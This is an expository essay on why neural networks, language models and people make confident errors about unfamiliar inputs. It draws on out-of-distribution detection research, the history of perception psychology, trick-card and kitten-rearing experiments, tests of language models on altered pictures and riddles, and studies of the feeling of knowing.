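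*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports more results that fit the hypothesis. For a network trained on digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise, and for one trained on CIFAR-10, resized pictures were harder to detect than cropped ones. Nearly any theory in which similar things are harder to tell apart would also predict this. The pattern isn't universal, since Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was more confident about smoothed noise than about photographs of new objects.

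### Novelty in the features that logits leave out

One objection is that networks may register novelty in features that the logits barely use. Rabinowitz and colleagues observe that the weights for a class are very small on many features that help to recognise other classes. This does no harm for known images. A new object may activate those features in an unusual pattern, but the small weights remove most of that evidence from the logits.

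In one example, a modern network trained on ImageNet produced an average logit of 8.959 for pictures of one known class and 8.143 for unfamiliar pictures that it put in the same class. The logits were nearly useless for telling the two groups apart, but the full feature vectors looked clearly different.

Their score compares an image with the average for its predicted class, using both unweighted features and weighted contributions, and multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. They evaluated it with a measure that counts a known image as a success only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. The results for two networks on NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images that avoids overlap with ImageNet, were as follows:

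| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Weighted contributions only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR score | 0.699 | 0.812 |

The feature vectors clearly contain useful information that the maximum logit doesn't use. The case for needing both kinds of feature is less convincing, because in the newer network, Hiera-H, either kind alone did almost as well as the full score. All three versions compare the features with those of a typical member of the class, ignoring the length of the feature vectors.

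It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting something new. An image can differ from the class average because expected features are missing, unexpected ones are active, or both, and the score doesn't separate these causes. Repeating the four-way breakdown of image 838 with the unweighted features would help. But an unexpected activation would still be a learned feature in an unusual place, so the hypothetical network without a feature for tentacles would still not detect them.

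Richer training could supply the missing features. A network trained on pictures from across the internet could well have learned to represent tentacles, which may partly explain why such a network did better in the tests by Li and colleagues. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) produces such features deliberately. Its training method pushes the features of example outliers into directions that every class weight ignores:

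$$z^\top w_k = 0 \quad \text{for every class } k$$

An outlier can then produce strong activity that adds nothing to any logit. A detector that uses the features could pick up this activity, but one that uses only the logits would still register the absence of familiar features.

Dietterich and Guyer think that relying on familiarity is an inherent result of learning from data that lacks the new classes. They compare a network trained this way to kittens raised seeing stripes of only one orientation. This seems right for the logits of an ordinary classifier and for objects whose parts the network never learned to represent. The claim is too strong for large pretrained networks, because their pretraining data may have included the "new" classes or their parts.

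### Sparser activations in language models

Language models have a last layer of the same general kind, so similar questions arise for text. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) suggests that the final layer of text classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2 may suppress signals of novelty. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, looked at a different property, namely how evenly activity is spread over the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model predicts the next token. Their main measure is the share of the total squared activation that falls on the largest k% of the numbers:

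$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

A higher share means a sparser state. If one number is 3 and nine others are 1, their squares sum to 18, and the top 10% accounts for 9 of that, or 50%. If the nine others shrink to 0.5, the share rises to 80%.

They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and about 70 billion parameters, and made the tasks harder in four ways:

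- mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, from the MATH-500 and DeepMath-103K collections;
- multiple-choice questions with 10, 15 or 20 options;
- questions accompanied by a text that contradicted what the model had learned;
- reasoning problems embedded in longer and longer contexts, up to about 64,000 tokens.

The last hidden state became sparser in all four cases. On MATH-500, three measures of sparsity correlated with the difficulty level at 0.89 or more, ignoring sign. Contradictory texts raised the share held by the top 5% of the numbers by about six percentage points. Earlier layers changed much less, and Jin and colleagues say that the effect is noisy for single questions. Sparsity could therefore be used to compare the difficulty of sets of questions, but it would be a poor measure of confidence in one answer. Jin and colleagues also chose worked examples for the prompt that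 matched a problem in sparsity. This gave 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500, against 75.2% for a competing method, a difference of seven problems.

#### Familiarity or difficulty?

Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. They argue that as a model masters a kind of input, it learns to spread the activity over more dimensions, while the activity for unfamiliar inputs stays concentrated on a few. This resembles the ten and six active features of Dietterich and Guyer, but the measurements are different. If every activation in a network falls by half, fewer features exceed a fixed threshold and the logits shrink, but the sparsity measure stays the same because it is a ratio. The individual numbers in a hidden state also may not correspond to recognisable features, so a sparser state doesn't show that familiar features are missing.

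Most of the tests also vary difficulty without clearly varying familiarity. Ten extra answer options make a question harder without making its subject less familiar. A competition problem is harder than a routine exercise but may have appeared on more websites. The contradictory texts come closest to testing novelty, though they also give the model two conflicting answers.

Jin and colleagues ran a better test. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of facts and rules, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. These are the results for the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,500 steps.

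| Questions | Accuracy | Share held by the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from training | 81% | 29.60% |
| New conclusions of a familiar kind | 63% | 29.75% |
| Conclusions outside the training distribution | 38% | 30.11% |

Sparsity rises as the questions move away from the training data, but only by half a percentage point, while accuracy falls by 43 points. The smaller models show no steady increase. Familiarity and difficulty also change together here, so even a larger effect would not show which one caused it.

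The changes during training raise another doubt. On a fixed set of training examples, the top 5% held about 27.5% of the activity before training, nearly 32% after 1,300 steps and about 27.8% after 5,000. The untrained model, for which nothing was familiar, spread its activity about as evenly as the fully trained one. An even spread therefore can't by itself be a sign of familiarity, although it might become one late in training.

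The present evidence therefore supports a link between sparsity and difficulty better than it supports a language-model version of the familiarity hypothesis. Comparing famous problems that a model still gets wrong with easy questions about invented objects would help separate the two explanations. If sparsity depends on familiarity, the questions about invented objects should produce sparser states, even when the model answers them correctly.

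## Perception as assimilation to familiar categories

Long before neural networks existed, psychologists argued that people recognise things by fitting them into categories they already have. They expected people to sometimes make the same mistake as a classifier that labels a fox "dog", but they differed on whether the person would notice anything odd.

### From Herbart to Hayek

The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart held that the mind contains "masses" of connected ideas, and that one of these masses takes in each new sensation and gives it its meaning. He called this process apperception. He developed his psychology in a textbook of 1816 and the two volumes of *Psychology as Science* (1824–25), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

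William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), illustrated this with a story from Heymann Steinthal, a later writer on apperception. A traveller offers to work out what five strangers on a train do for a living, and asks each of them what destroys the thing it has brought forth. A scientist answers "natural force", a soldier "war", a philologist "Kronos", a journalist "revolution" and a farmer "a boar". The story is probably invented, but it illustrates the theory's claim that the same input produces different results in different minds, depending on what each mind already contains.

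James preferred the word "assimilation". He thought that a sensation spreads along paths in the brain worn by earlier experience, and that these paths lead to "definite and probable things". He meant that we see one particular object, not a jumble of parts, and that this object is the most common cause of that sensation. The same process produces an illusion when the cause is unusual.

His best example uses the pseudoscope, an instrument that shows each eye the picture meant for the other. Solid objects then look hollow, but only if they might well be hollow. A human face never looks hollow, because a hollow face would go against everything the viewer has learned about faces.

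People show the same tendency with unfamiliar objects. James reports that some Polynesians called the first horses they saw "pigs", and that his two-year-old son called an orange a "ball", whole eggs "potatoes" and a folding corkscrew "bad-scissors". "Bad-scissors" suggests that the boy noticed the poor fit but still used the nearest word he had.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget separated two processes that usually happen together. In assimilation, a child treats a new thing as a case of something familiar, as when a baby sucks a rattle the way it sucks everything else. In accommodation, the child's existing pattern changes to suit the thing, and the baby learns to open its mouth wider. Steinthal had already described something similar, in which a child who has seen only four-cornered tables recognises a round one as a table, and from then on its idea of a table includes round ones.

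Jerome Bruner, an American psychologist, stated this view most precisely in "On Perceptual Readiness" (1957). He argued that all perception involves categorising, and that some categories are more accessible than others because the person expects or needs the things in them. When a category is highly accessible, the person needs less evidence to apply it and places a wider range of inputs in it. They may also overlook a less accessible category that fits better.

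In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a theory of how the nervous system sorts its signals. In his account, past experience links nerve impulses to one another, the links form classes, and we perceive only the properties that a thing has as a member of such classes. He concluded that an event of an entirely new kind, whose impulses reach the brain for the first time, "could not be perceived at all".

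James therefore predicts that we mistake new things for familiar ones, while Hayek predicts that we don't perceive them at all. But they may be talking about different degrees of novelty. A horse's outline, colour and movement produce familiar kinds of impulses even in someone who has never seen one, so that person can see an animal and call it a pig. Hayek's claim applies only when the impulses themselves are of a new kind, as with the octopus tentacles that the imaginary classifier in the last section had no feature for.

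### The argument and its objections

The view can serve as an argument about confidence:

1. To perceive something is to classify it.
2. The classes come from past experience.
3. So a new thing goes into the nearest familiar class.
4. Nothing in that process need signal that the fit is poor.

If all four claims are true, a person or a network can be confident and wrong about something new without any warning. None of the writers above puts the argument in exactly this form, and some describe ways of noticing a poor fit.

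#### Is all perception classification?

*Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) defines categorising as treating different things as the same. The psychologist James Gibson denied that seeing depends on categorising. He argued that the light reaching a moving observer already contains enough information about surfaces, distances and possible actions, so the observer only has to pick it up. Someone walking through a strange building can see that a gap is wide enough to pass through without deciding what kind of gap it is.

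A defender can reply that "wide enough to pass through" is itself a category. Lupyan counts an animal as categorising when it recognises a new substance as edible. But this reply weakens the argument, because one can see that an unknown object is small enough to hold without mistaking it for a familiar one. Classification leads to the errors that James described only when the classes are kinds of object, such as pigs and balls.

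Neisser criticised theories in which detectors respond to features of an image and later stages combine the results with stored information. He proposed instead that what we know guides where we look, and that what we find there changes what we know. Familiar categories therefore play a large role in perception, but new observations can repeatedly correct them.

Another objection is that we can see things for which we have no concept. Gareth Evans pointed out that people can tell apart many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. John McDowell replied that a person can always form a concept on the spot, such as "that shade". The dispute matters less here than in philosophy, because a person who sees an exact shade may still report it as "red", and a classifier has to choose one of its labels however much detail its features contain.

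#### How could anyone learn a new category?

Children learn to tell oranges from balls, so people can't simply put every new thing into an old class. James says we put a new experience under whichever old heading needs the least change, and that the heading then changes. Hayek describes how a class can split. A person expects two things that look alike to behave alike, and when they fail to do so enough times, the person sorts them differently.

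Thomas Kuhn described the same thing in science. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, he argues that a discovery begins when researchers notice something that violates their expectations, and ends only when they have adjusted the theory so that they expect what had seemed anomalous.

These replies limit the argument to early encounters, before the failures have accumulated. This limit matters less for a trained network, because its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it can make the same mistake about a new object a thousand times. A language model can respond to a correction in its prompt, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

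If we decide which class was "nearest" only after seeing which one a person chose, no result could count against the argument. A test has to specify the expected error in advance, and the experiments described below mostly do this by changing one detail of something very familiar.

#### Does a poor fit give a signal?

According to many theories, the brain constantly predicts its input and registers the errors. Hayek held a version of this view, describing a model of the surroundings that predicts events while new signals check and correct it. He also described the dizziness people feel when an assumption they hadn't noticed turns out to be wrong, as when someone on apparently level ground comes to a precipice. Bruner's 1957 theory also includes a mismatch signal.

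Whether a poor fit produces a signal depends on what the person or network was able to predict. James repeats Darwin's report that the people of Tierra del Fuego wondered at the expedition's small boats but took the big ship as a matter of course. James thought we feel no wonder at things so far beyond us that we have no standard to measure them by. The anecdote is thin evidence, but the point is a good one. A prediction error requires a prediction, so a system that doesn't represent some property can't register an error about it.

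A signal of poor fit can also occur when the category is right. For example, a familiar object may seem to have the wrong colour because the light is odd. The argument's last step is therefore plausible if it is limited to the claim that a poor fit *may* go unnoticed, which experiments would have to test.

### Trick playing cards

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, including between one and four trick cards whose colour didn't match their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. A tachistoscope flashed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every flash, the students reported everything they saw or thought they saw. A card counted as recognised after two correct reports in a row.

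The students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but about 10% of the trick cards were still unrecognised after one second.

Bruner and Postman sorted students' reports on trick cards into four types: dominance, compromise, disruption and correct recognition. In dominance, the most common, the student saw an ordinary card. Students shown a red six of spades, for example, reported a normal six of spades or a normal six of hearts, often "with considerable assurance". In compromise, the student saw a colour between the expected and the real one. In disruption, the student could no longer make sense of the card.

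| Reaction | Trick cards | Normal cards |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 27 of 28 students | 7% of students |
| Compromise, red cards | 50% of students | 15% of students |
| Compromise, black cards | 11% of students | none |
| Disruption | 16 of 28 students | none |

James's account predicts the dominance reports, but they also show that "nearest" can mean nearest in colour or nearest in shape. Of the 27 students who made such errors, 19 had a clear preference, with some going mostly by colour and others by shape, so one person saw a red spade as a heart and another saw it as a black spade.

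The compromises fit James's account less well. He thought that when two objects compete, we see first one and then the other, not a mixture. But students described the red spades and clubs as purple, brown, "rusty black" or black in red light. An older experiment by Karl Duncker, which Bruner and Postman cite, measured a similar effect. He used hidden red light to illuminate a leaf and a donkey cut from the same green felt, and viewers matched their colours on a wheel. Viewers used 60 degrees of green for the leaf and 39 for the donkey, presumably because leaves are usually green.

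#### Why a confident mistake can be reasonable

Even a careful observer can mistake a black heart for a spade. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a glimpse are the prior odds multiplied by how much more likely the glimpse is with one card than with the other. Suppose that a student's experience makes a spade 10,000 times more likely than a black heart, and that the glimpse is 100 times more likely to come from a black heart. The odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of the spade, a probability of about 99%. That confidence would be well calibrated in ordinary card games, but it fails in the experiment because black hearts are much more common there than in the student's past experience.

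If a few trick cards bring the starting odds against a black heart down to 10 to 1, the same glimpse leaves the black heart favoured by 10 to 1. The students improved in roughly this way. The threshold for a trick card was 360 milliseconds if it was the first card shown and 420 if only normal cards had come before it. It fell to 230 after one trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards evidently didn't help, but Bruner and Postman admit that their design can't fully separate practice from changed expectations.

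The overall threshold of 114 milliseconds is hard to reconcile with these figures. At most half of the trick cards can have followed two others, so a plain average would be at least about 190 milliseconds. The overall figure may be a median or leave out the cards that nobody recognised.

Bayes' rule also doesn't explain the most stubborn errors. One student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. In six cases a student kept giving the same kind of wrong answer for more than 50 flashes and never recognised the card, even though the flashes lasted up to a full second, which is plenty of time to see a heart. Bruner and Postman suggest that a guess becomes fixed once it has been slightly confirmed, and a black heart matches a spade in colour and partly in shape.

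#### The sense that something is wrong

Disruption never happened with normal cards. One student, shown a red spade for 300 milliseconds, said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Others reported that something was wrong with a card but could not say what, while still naming the wrong suit. Six students complained that the symbols were upside down or turned the wrong way. They were right, since hearts and spades point in opposite directions on a card, and four of the six went on to recognise it.

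So people did notice that something was wrong, though they noticed late and were sometimes mistaken about what it was. In an extra experiment with cards from a magic shop, including a "fifteen of diamonds" with eleven diamonds on it, only the number was odd. People often became unsure first about the number, then about the suit and the colour, and occasionally about the size of the card.

#### Seeing or guessing?

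The scoring makes normal cards look easier than they are. On a normal card the suit determines the colour, so a student who has seen a spade can report "black" without having seen the colour. On a trick card the same inference gives a wrong answer. This must account for part of the difference between 28 milliseconds for normal cards and 114 for trick cards. Bruner and Postman acknowledge that a correct report on a normal card may be a dominance response.

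It is also unclear whether expectations changed what the students saw or only how they interpreted it. *Top down and bottom up influences on observation* (Brewer and Loschky, 2005) describes a review by William Brewer and Bruce Lambert, who concluded that a scientist's theories probably have the most influence on the interpretation and evaluation of data. The purple spades suggest that expectations affected how the cards looked, but a student who saw a dim, uncertain colour might have chosen "purple" as the best description.

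*Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (Horner and Tung, 2011) re-examined the experiment. The *On the Perception of Incongruity* page in FORRT's replication database lists it as the only replication and gives the outcome as mixed. The page quotes one sentence: "These findings are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities." This challenges Bruner and Postman's claim that people ward off the unexpected. Trick cards could still take longer to recognise for simpler reasons, such as the starting odds or the scoring.

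### Kittens reared among stripes

The students had seen hearts and the colour black thousands of times, so only the combination was new. To find out what happens when the basic features are also unfamiliar, researchers have to control what an animal sees from birth.

In "Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment" (1970), Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper described raising kittens in the dark, except for about five hours a day in a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes on its walls. A wide collar stopped the kittens from seeing their own bodies. After about five months, a kitten raised with vertical stripes would follow an upright rod but ignore the same rod held level, and a kitten raised with horizontal stripes did the reverse. The researchers recorded from the visual cortex of two of the animals and found no cells that responded best to lines close to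 the orientation the animal had not been shown.

The kittens behaved as if a horizontal rod wasn't there. They did not appear to mistake it for a vertical one, so the result looks more like Hayek's prediction than James's.

Later work made the result less clear. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the cylinder experiment in 1975 and did not find the bias. They sampled cells at regular intervals, without knowing how each cat had been raised. Other experiments found an effect when kittens wore goggles that showed each eye only one orientation. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues used optical imaging to map larger areas of cortex in cats raised among stripes. The orientation the cats had seen took up to twice the area of the others, but cells for every orientation were still present.

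Experience therefore seems to strengthen some existing detectors at the expense of others, rather than create them. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that all classes come from past experience, since the animal can do some of the sorting before it has seen anything. It also weakens Dietterich and Guyer's comparison of these kittens to classifiers, because an artificial network starts from random weights and has no features for objects until it is trained.

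### Altered pictures, riddles and clinical questions

Researchers have given language models a test much like the students' trick cards. They take something a model must have encountered many times, change one detail, and ask a question whose answer depends on that detail.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo, Khai-Nguyen Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count the parts in altered versions of familiar pictures, such as a dog with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. They had no trouble with the ordinary versions, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was about 17%, and only about 2% for animals with an extra leg. Asking them to check their answers or to rely only on the image raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

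Success on ordinary pictures has the same weakness as the students' success with normal cards, because both could come from memory. A model that recognised a dog and answered "four" without counting the legs would get every ordinary dog right and every five-legged dog wrong.

Poor counting is another possible explanation. About three-quarters of the wrong answers gave the number that belongs to the familiar version, which suggests that they came from memory. But someone who miscounts five legs by one will also say "four" about half the time, so some of these answers may be counting errors. The effect of writing the subject's name on the image is better evidence for memory, since adding "Adidas" lowered accuracy further without making the stripes any harder to count.

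#### Riddles with a changed phrase

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash. The father dies, and the boy's surgeon says, "I can't operate, he is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. In a 2025 study of medical ethics questions, Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle so that it plainly stated that the father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

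Kai Yan and colleagues tested this more widely in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), using simple arithmetic and reasoning problems. Changing a single phrase in a problem's conditions could reduce the performance of top models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%.

A model may answer an altered riddle wrongly because it treats the change as a typing error and answers the question the user probably meant, rather than because it fails to notice the change. Similarly, when researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. One way to separate the two explanations is to tell the model in advance that the question is correct as written.

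#### Clinical questions and measured confidence

These errors don't show how confident the models were. Jonathan Kim, Anna Podlasek and colleagues measured both errors and confidence in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025). They wrote 100 medical questions, called mARC-QA, in which a detail in the case makes the usual answer wrong. A question in this style might give every reason to measure a patient's blood pressure in the left arm, but also mention that the patient has lost that arm.

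Physicians averaged 66% on the set, and the models, including o1 and several from Google's Gemini family, did worse. Kim and colleagues estimated the models' confidence from how consistently they gave the same answer, and found them overconfident because their answers were consistent much more often than they were correct. We would expect this if a familiar pattern produced the errors, because a model that strongly favors the usual answer will give it again on the next attempt.

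These results show that checking output consistency can be a poor way to detect errors when a familiar answer is wrong. They don't show how often such mistakes would happen in a clinic, because the questions were designed to provoke habitual answers.

#### Newer models

The models in these tests are now one to two years old, and several have had more than one successor. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search and other tools switched off.

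In one test, a model is given a paragraph about a scientist that could apply to either of two similar people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out, and has to choose between the two names. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. In many cases, a model gave the decisive fact correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so its error didn't come from missing knowledge.

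The other test covers everyday choices. Hu and colleagues started with pairs of words that people strongly associate, had a GPT model write situations in which the association suggests the wrong action, and filtered them to 500 questions. One question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

| Model family | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
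|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 36.4% |

The tenfold difference between the best and worst models shows that falling for a familiar association isn't a fixed property of language models. The results can't show how much models have improved since 2025, because the questions are different. A GPT model wrote the questions, which may also have affected the GPT result.

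### Similar errors and different causes

People and models both tend to err towards the familiar version. The students saw ordinary spades, the image models counted four legs, and the riddle-solvers named the mother. The assimilation argument depends on such errors being predictable before the test, and in each case they were.

It is harder to show that the errors have the same cause. Hu and colleagues offer a theory for language models that resembles James's account of worn paths. A prompt z activates cues k, such as a striking word, and each cue suggests tasks t. The model's answer y is a weighted mixture over all such paths:

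$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t)$$

Before the prompt has any influence, each path's weight is how often its cue appeared in training multiplied by how often the task came with that cue. Suppose one scientist's name makes up 9% of the cues and another's makes up 1%, and the relevant task follows each name 80% of the time. The weights are 0.072 and 0.008, so the path from the more common name starts with nine times the weight.

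The theory then assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two candidates, so the more frequent path must win. But this assumption can't hold in general, because the rest of the prompt contains the decisive fact. If that fact didn't influence the choice, the best configuration could hardly have been wrong on only 2.5% of the questions. The theory therefore describes what happens when a model ignores the fact, but doesn't explain why it ignores some facts and uses others.

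Another, simpler reason why people and models would make similar errors is that models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up many of the same associations. Hu and colleagues could use associations collected from human volunteers as bait for language models. Two systems with the same associations will often make the same mistakes, even if they store and use them differently.

#### Sentences that fool people more than models

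If the mechanism were the same, models should also fall for the sentences that reliably fool people. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested this with three kinds of sentence:

- "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means;
- "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, though it literally means the opposite;
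- "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", where "ever" is ungrammatical but the earlier "no" makes it seem acceptable, at least to people reading quickly.

The head-injury sentence comes closest to assimilation, because people replace an absurd message with the sensible one it resembles.

The models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3, released between 2018 and 2022. For each kind of illusion, the researchers used 32 sets of sentences, each with an illusion sentence and a similar one that people clearly reject. They measured the perplexity of the whole sentence and the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability in context) of one critical word. A model counted as fooled if the illusion sentence was significantly less surprising to it than the one people reject.

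Each illusion was tested eight times, on four models with two measures, surprisal and perplexity. The illusion appeared in at most two tests for the first kind of sentence and two for the second. For the third kind, it appeared in all four models with surprisal but in none with perplexity. When "no" was replaced with other negative words, such as "never" or "didn't", some models showed an illusion that people do not.

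The models assigned a lower probability to "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" than to a version that makes no sense, so they had trouble with the negatives themselves and were not simply reading more literally than people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models don't make the errors that people make, but also lack the knowledge to avoid them.

This is evidence against a shared mechanism in small, older models, and it may not apply to current ones. A model could also assign a sentence low perplexity and still explain it correctly when asked, so low perplexity doesn't establish misunderstanding. But the result does show that similar errors on altered pictures and riddles aren't enough to conclude that people and models process all misleading input alike.

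Over repeated flashes, many of the students with the trick cards became uneasy about a card before they could say what was wrong with it. A model that answers "four legs", by contrast, gives one answer to one picture, and that answer doesn't show whether the model failed to represent the fifth leg or represented it and gave the familiar answer anyway. A probe might find a signal of the fifth leg in the model's activations, as probes have found information about correctness that verbalized confidence leaves out.

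## When ease of processing is evidence of truth or knowledge

A student who calls a red six of spades a six of hearts has misperceived the card. Familiarity can also sway people's judgement of things they perceive correctly. Someone can read the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" correctly without knowing whether it is true. When people have little other evidence, they judge whether it is true partly by fluency, the ease with which they take the sentence in.

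Bernstein (2005) lists many judgements that fluency affects, such as how clear something looks and how much people like it. Three kinds of judgement matter for confidence: "I have met this before", "I know the answer" and "this is true". The same feeling of ease can lead to any of the three, but each is correct under different conditions. For example, someone who has heard a false rumour twenty times is right that they have met it before, but would be wrong to conclude that it is true. A language model's confidence in its own answer is most like "I know the answer", so experiments on the other two judgements bear on it less directly.

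### Recognising a word that was never shown

An experiment by Whittlesea and Williams shows that recognition doesn't depend on ease of processing alone. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the experiment. People first read real words, invented words that are easy to pronounce, such as HENSION, and invented words that are hard to pronounce, such as STOFWUS. They then saw old and new items and had to say which they had seen before. People processed the real words fastest, so if ease alone produced recognition, they should have mistaken new real words for old ones most often. Instead, they made this mistake most often with new invented words that were easy to pronounce.

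The explanation is that people expect a real word to be easy to read, so they don't take its ease as a sign that they have seen it before. When a meaningless string of letters is unexpectedly easy to read, they attribute the surprise to having seen it before. Judgements of truth follow a similar pattern. Hansen and colleagues found that easy statements seemed especially true after a run of moderately easy ones.

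Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency in language models, doesn't account for how fluent a sentence is expected to be. A sentence made of stock phrases has low perplexity even if that is normal for sentences of its kind.

### The feeling of knowing

Most people have felt sure that they know a name they can't recall. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. In the usual test, people who fail to recall an answer predict whether they would recognise it, and then try to pick it out. Their predictions are better than chance but, according to Koriat (1993), far from perfect.

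One explanation is that the answer is in memory and people get an early glimpse of it. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with arithmetic. People saw problems such as 23 × 27, some many times. They had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it, and they could earn more by retrieving if the answer was correct and on time.

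Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw a whole problem and how often they saw its parts, so a person might have seen 23 and 27 in many other problems without ever learning their product. The frequency of the parts predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did, although the feeling had at first seemed to follow that knowledge. Partly recalling the answer can't explain why people felt they knew a product they had never learned.

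Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording scalp electrical activity. They included an invented operation called "sharp", so that participants had to learn some answers from scratch. To work out 24 # 16, for example, one adds the tens digits, adds the units digits, multiplies the two sums and triples the result, which gives 90. Of the 35 participants, 19 provided usable data for the main comparison. The more often participants had seen a problem, the more often they chose to retrieve the answer and the more often the retrieved answer was right. Familiarity was therefore a useful guide in ordinary cases. About 200 milliseconds after the problem appeared, long before anyone could give an answer, the recordings differed between successful retrievals and calculations.

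These choices are an imperfect measure of confidence, however. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, so retrieval was worth trying whenever its chance of success exceeded 10%. Someone who chose "retrieve" may have thought that they probably didn't know the answer. Retrieval attempts succeeded only 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment, which need not indicate serious overconfidence.

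Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) measured the feeling of knowing directly. People learned pairs of words, and some of the first words later appeared again with a new partner. This gave people more practice with the first word but made its original partner harder to remember. Their feeling of knowing rose with how often they had seen the first word, not with how well they remembered the second.

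Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, changed recall and the feeling of knowing independently. When people produced the second word of a pair themselves instead of reading it, they later recalled it better, but their feeling of knowing didn't change. When they had rated the pleasantness of the first word beforehand, their feeling of knowing grew stronger, but their recall didn't improve. In another experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, prior exposure to the answer also strengthened the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe thought this experiment had difficulties and ran a fourth to correct them.

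#### How much comes to mind

Asher Koriat proposed a rival account, in which the feeling depends on how much comes to mind when a person searches for the answer. Someone trying to recall who wrote an opera may think of an Italian name, a first letter and a tune. The feeling is stronger when more fragments come to mind and when they come more easily. People have no separate way to check each fragment, so wrong ones can strengthen the feeling as much as right ones. On this account, the feeling is usually helpful because most of what comes to mind is right.

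The accounts make different predictions about a familiar question that brings nothing to mind. The person should still feel that they know the answer if familiarity with the question is enough, but not if the feeling depends on what comes to mind. According to Koriat (1995), familiarity had received the most experimental attention of the inference-based explanations by the mid-1990s.

*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) later combined the two in one model. In this model, familiarity affects the feeling of knowing first. If the question is familiar enough, the person then searches memory, and what comes up adds to the feeling. This would explain why Reder and Ritter found such a strong effect of familiarity, since 850 milliseconds leaves little time for a search.

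The familiarity of a question and the ease of producing answers can both mislead a language model too. The question about Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation has a familiar form, and the chatbot easily produced plausible titles. A person using Koriat's rule would feel confident because so much came to mind.

#### Claiming to know things that don't exist

People sometimes claim knowledge they can't have, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that didn't exist.

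The quiz changed how people saw their own expertise, not how easily they read the names, so the result shows that people infer what they know partly from what they think they are good at. Fluency could also contribute to overclaiming, because the invented term is made of familiar words, "annualized" and "credit", just as an unlearned multiplication is made of familiar numbers. Testing this would require comparing invented terms made of common words with ones made of rare words.

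### The illusory truth effect

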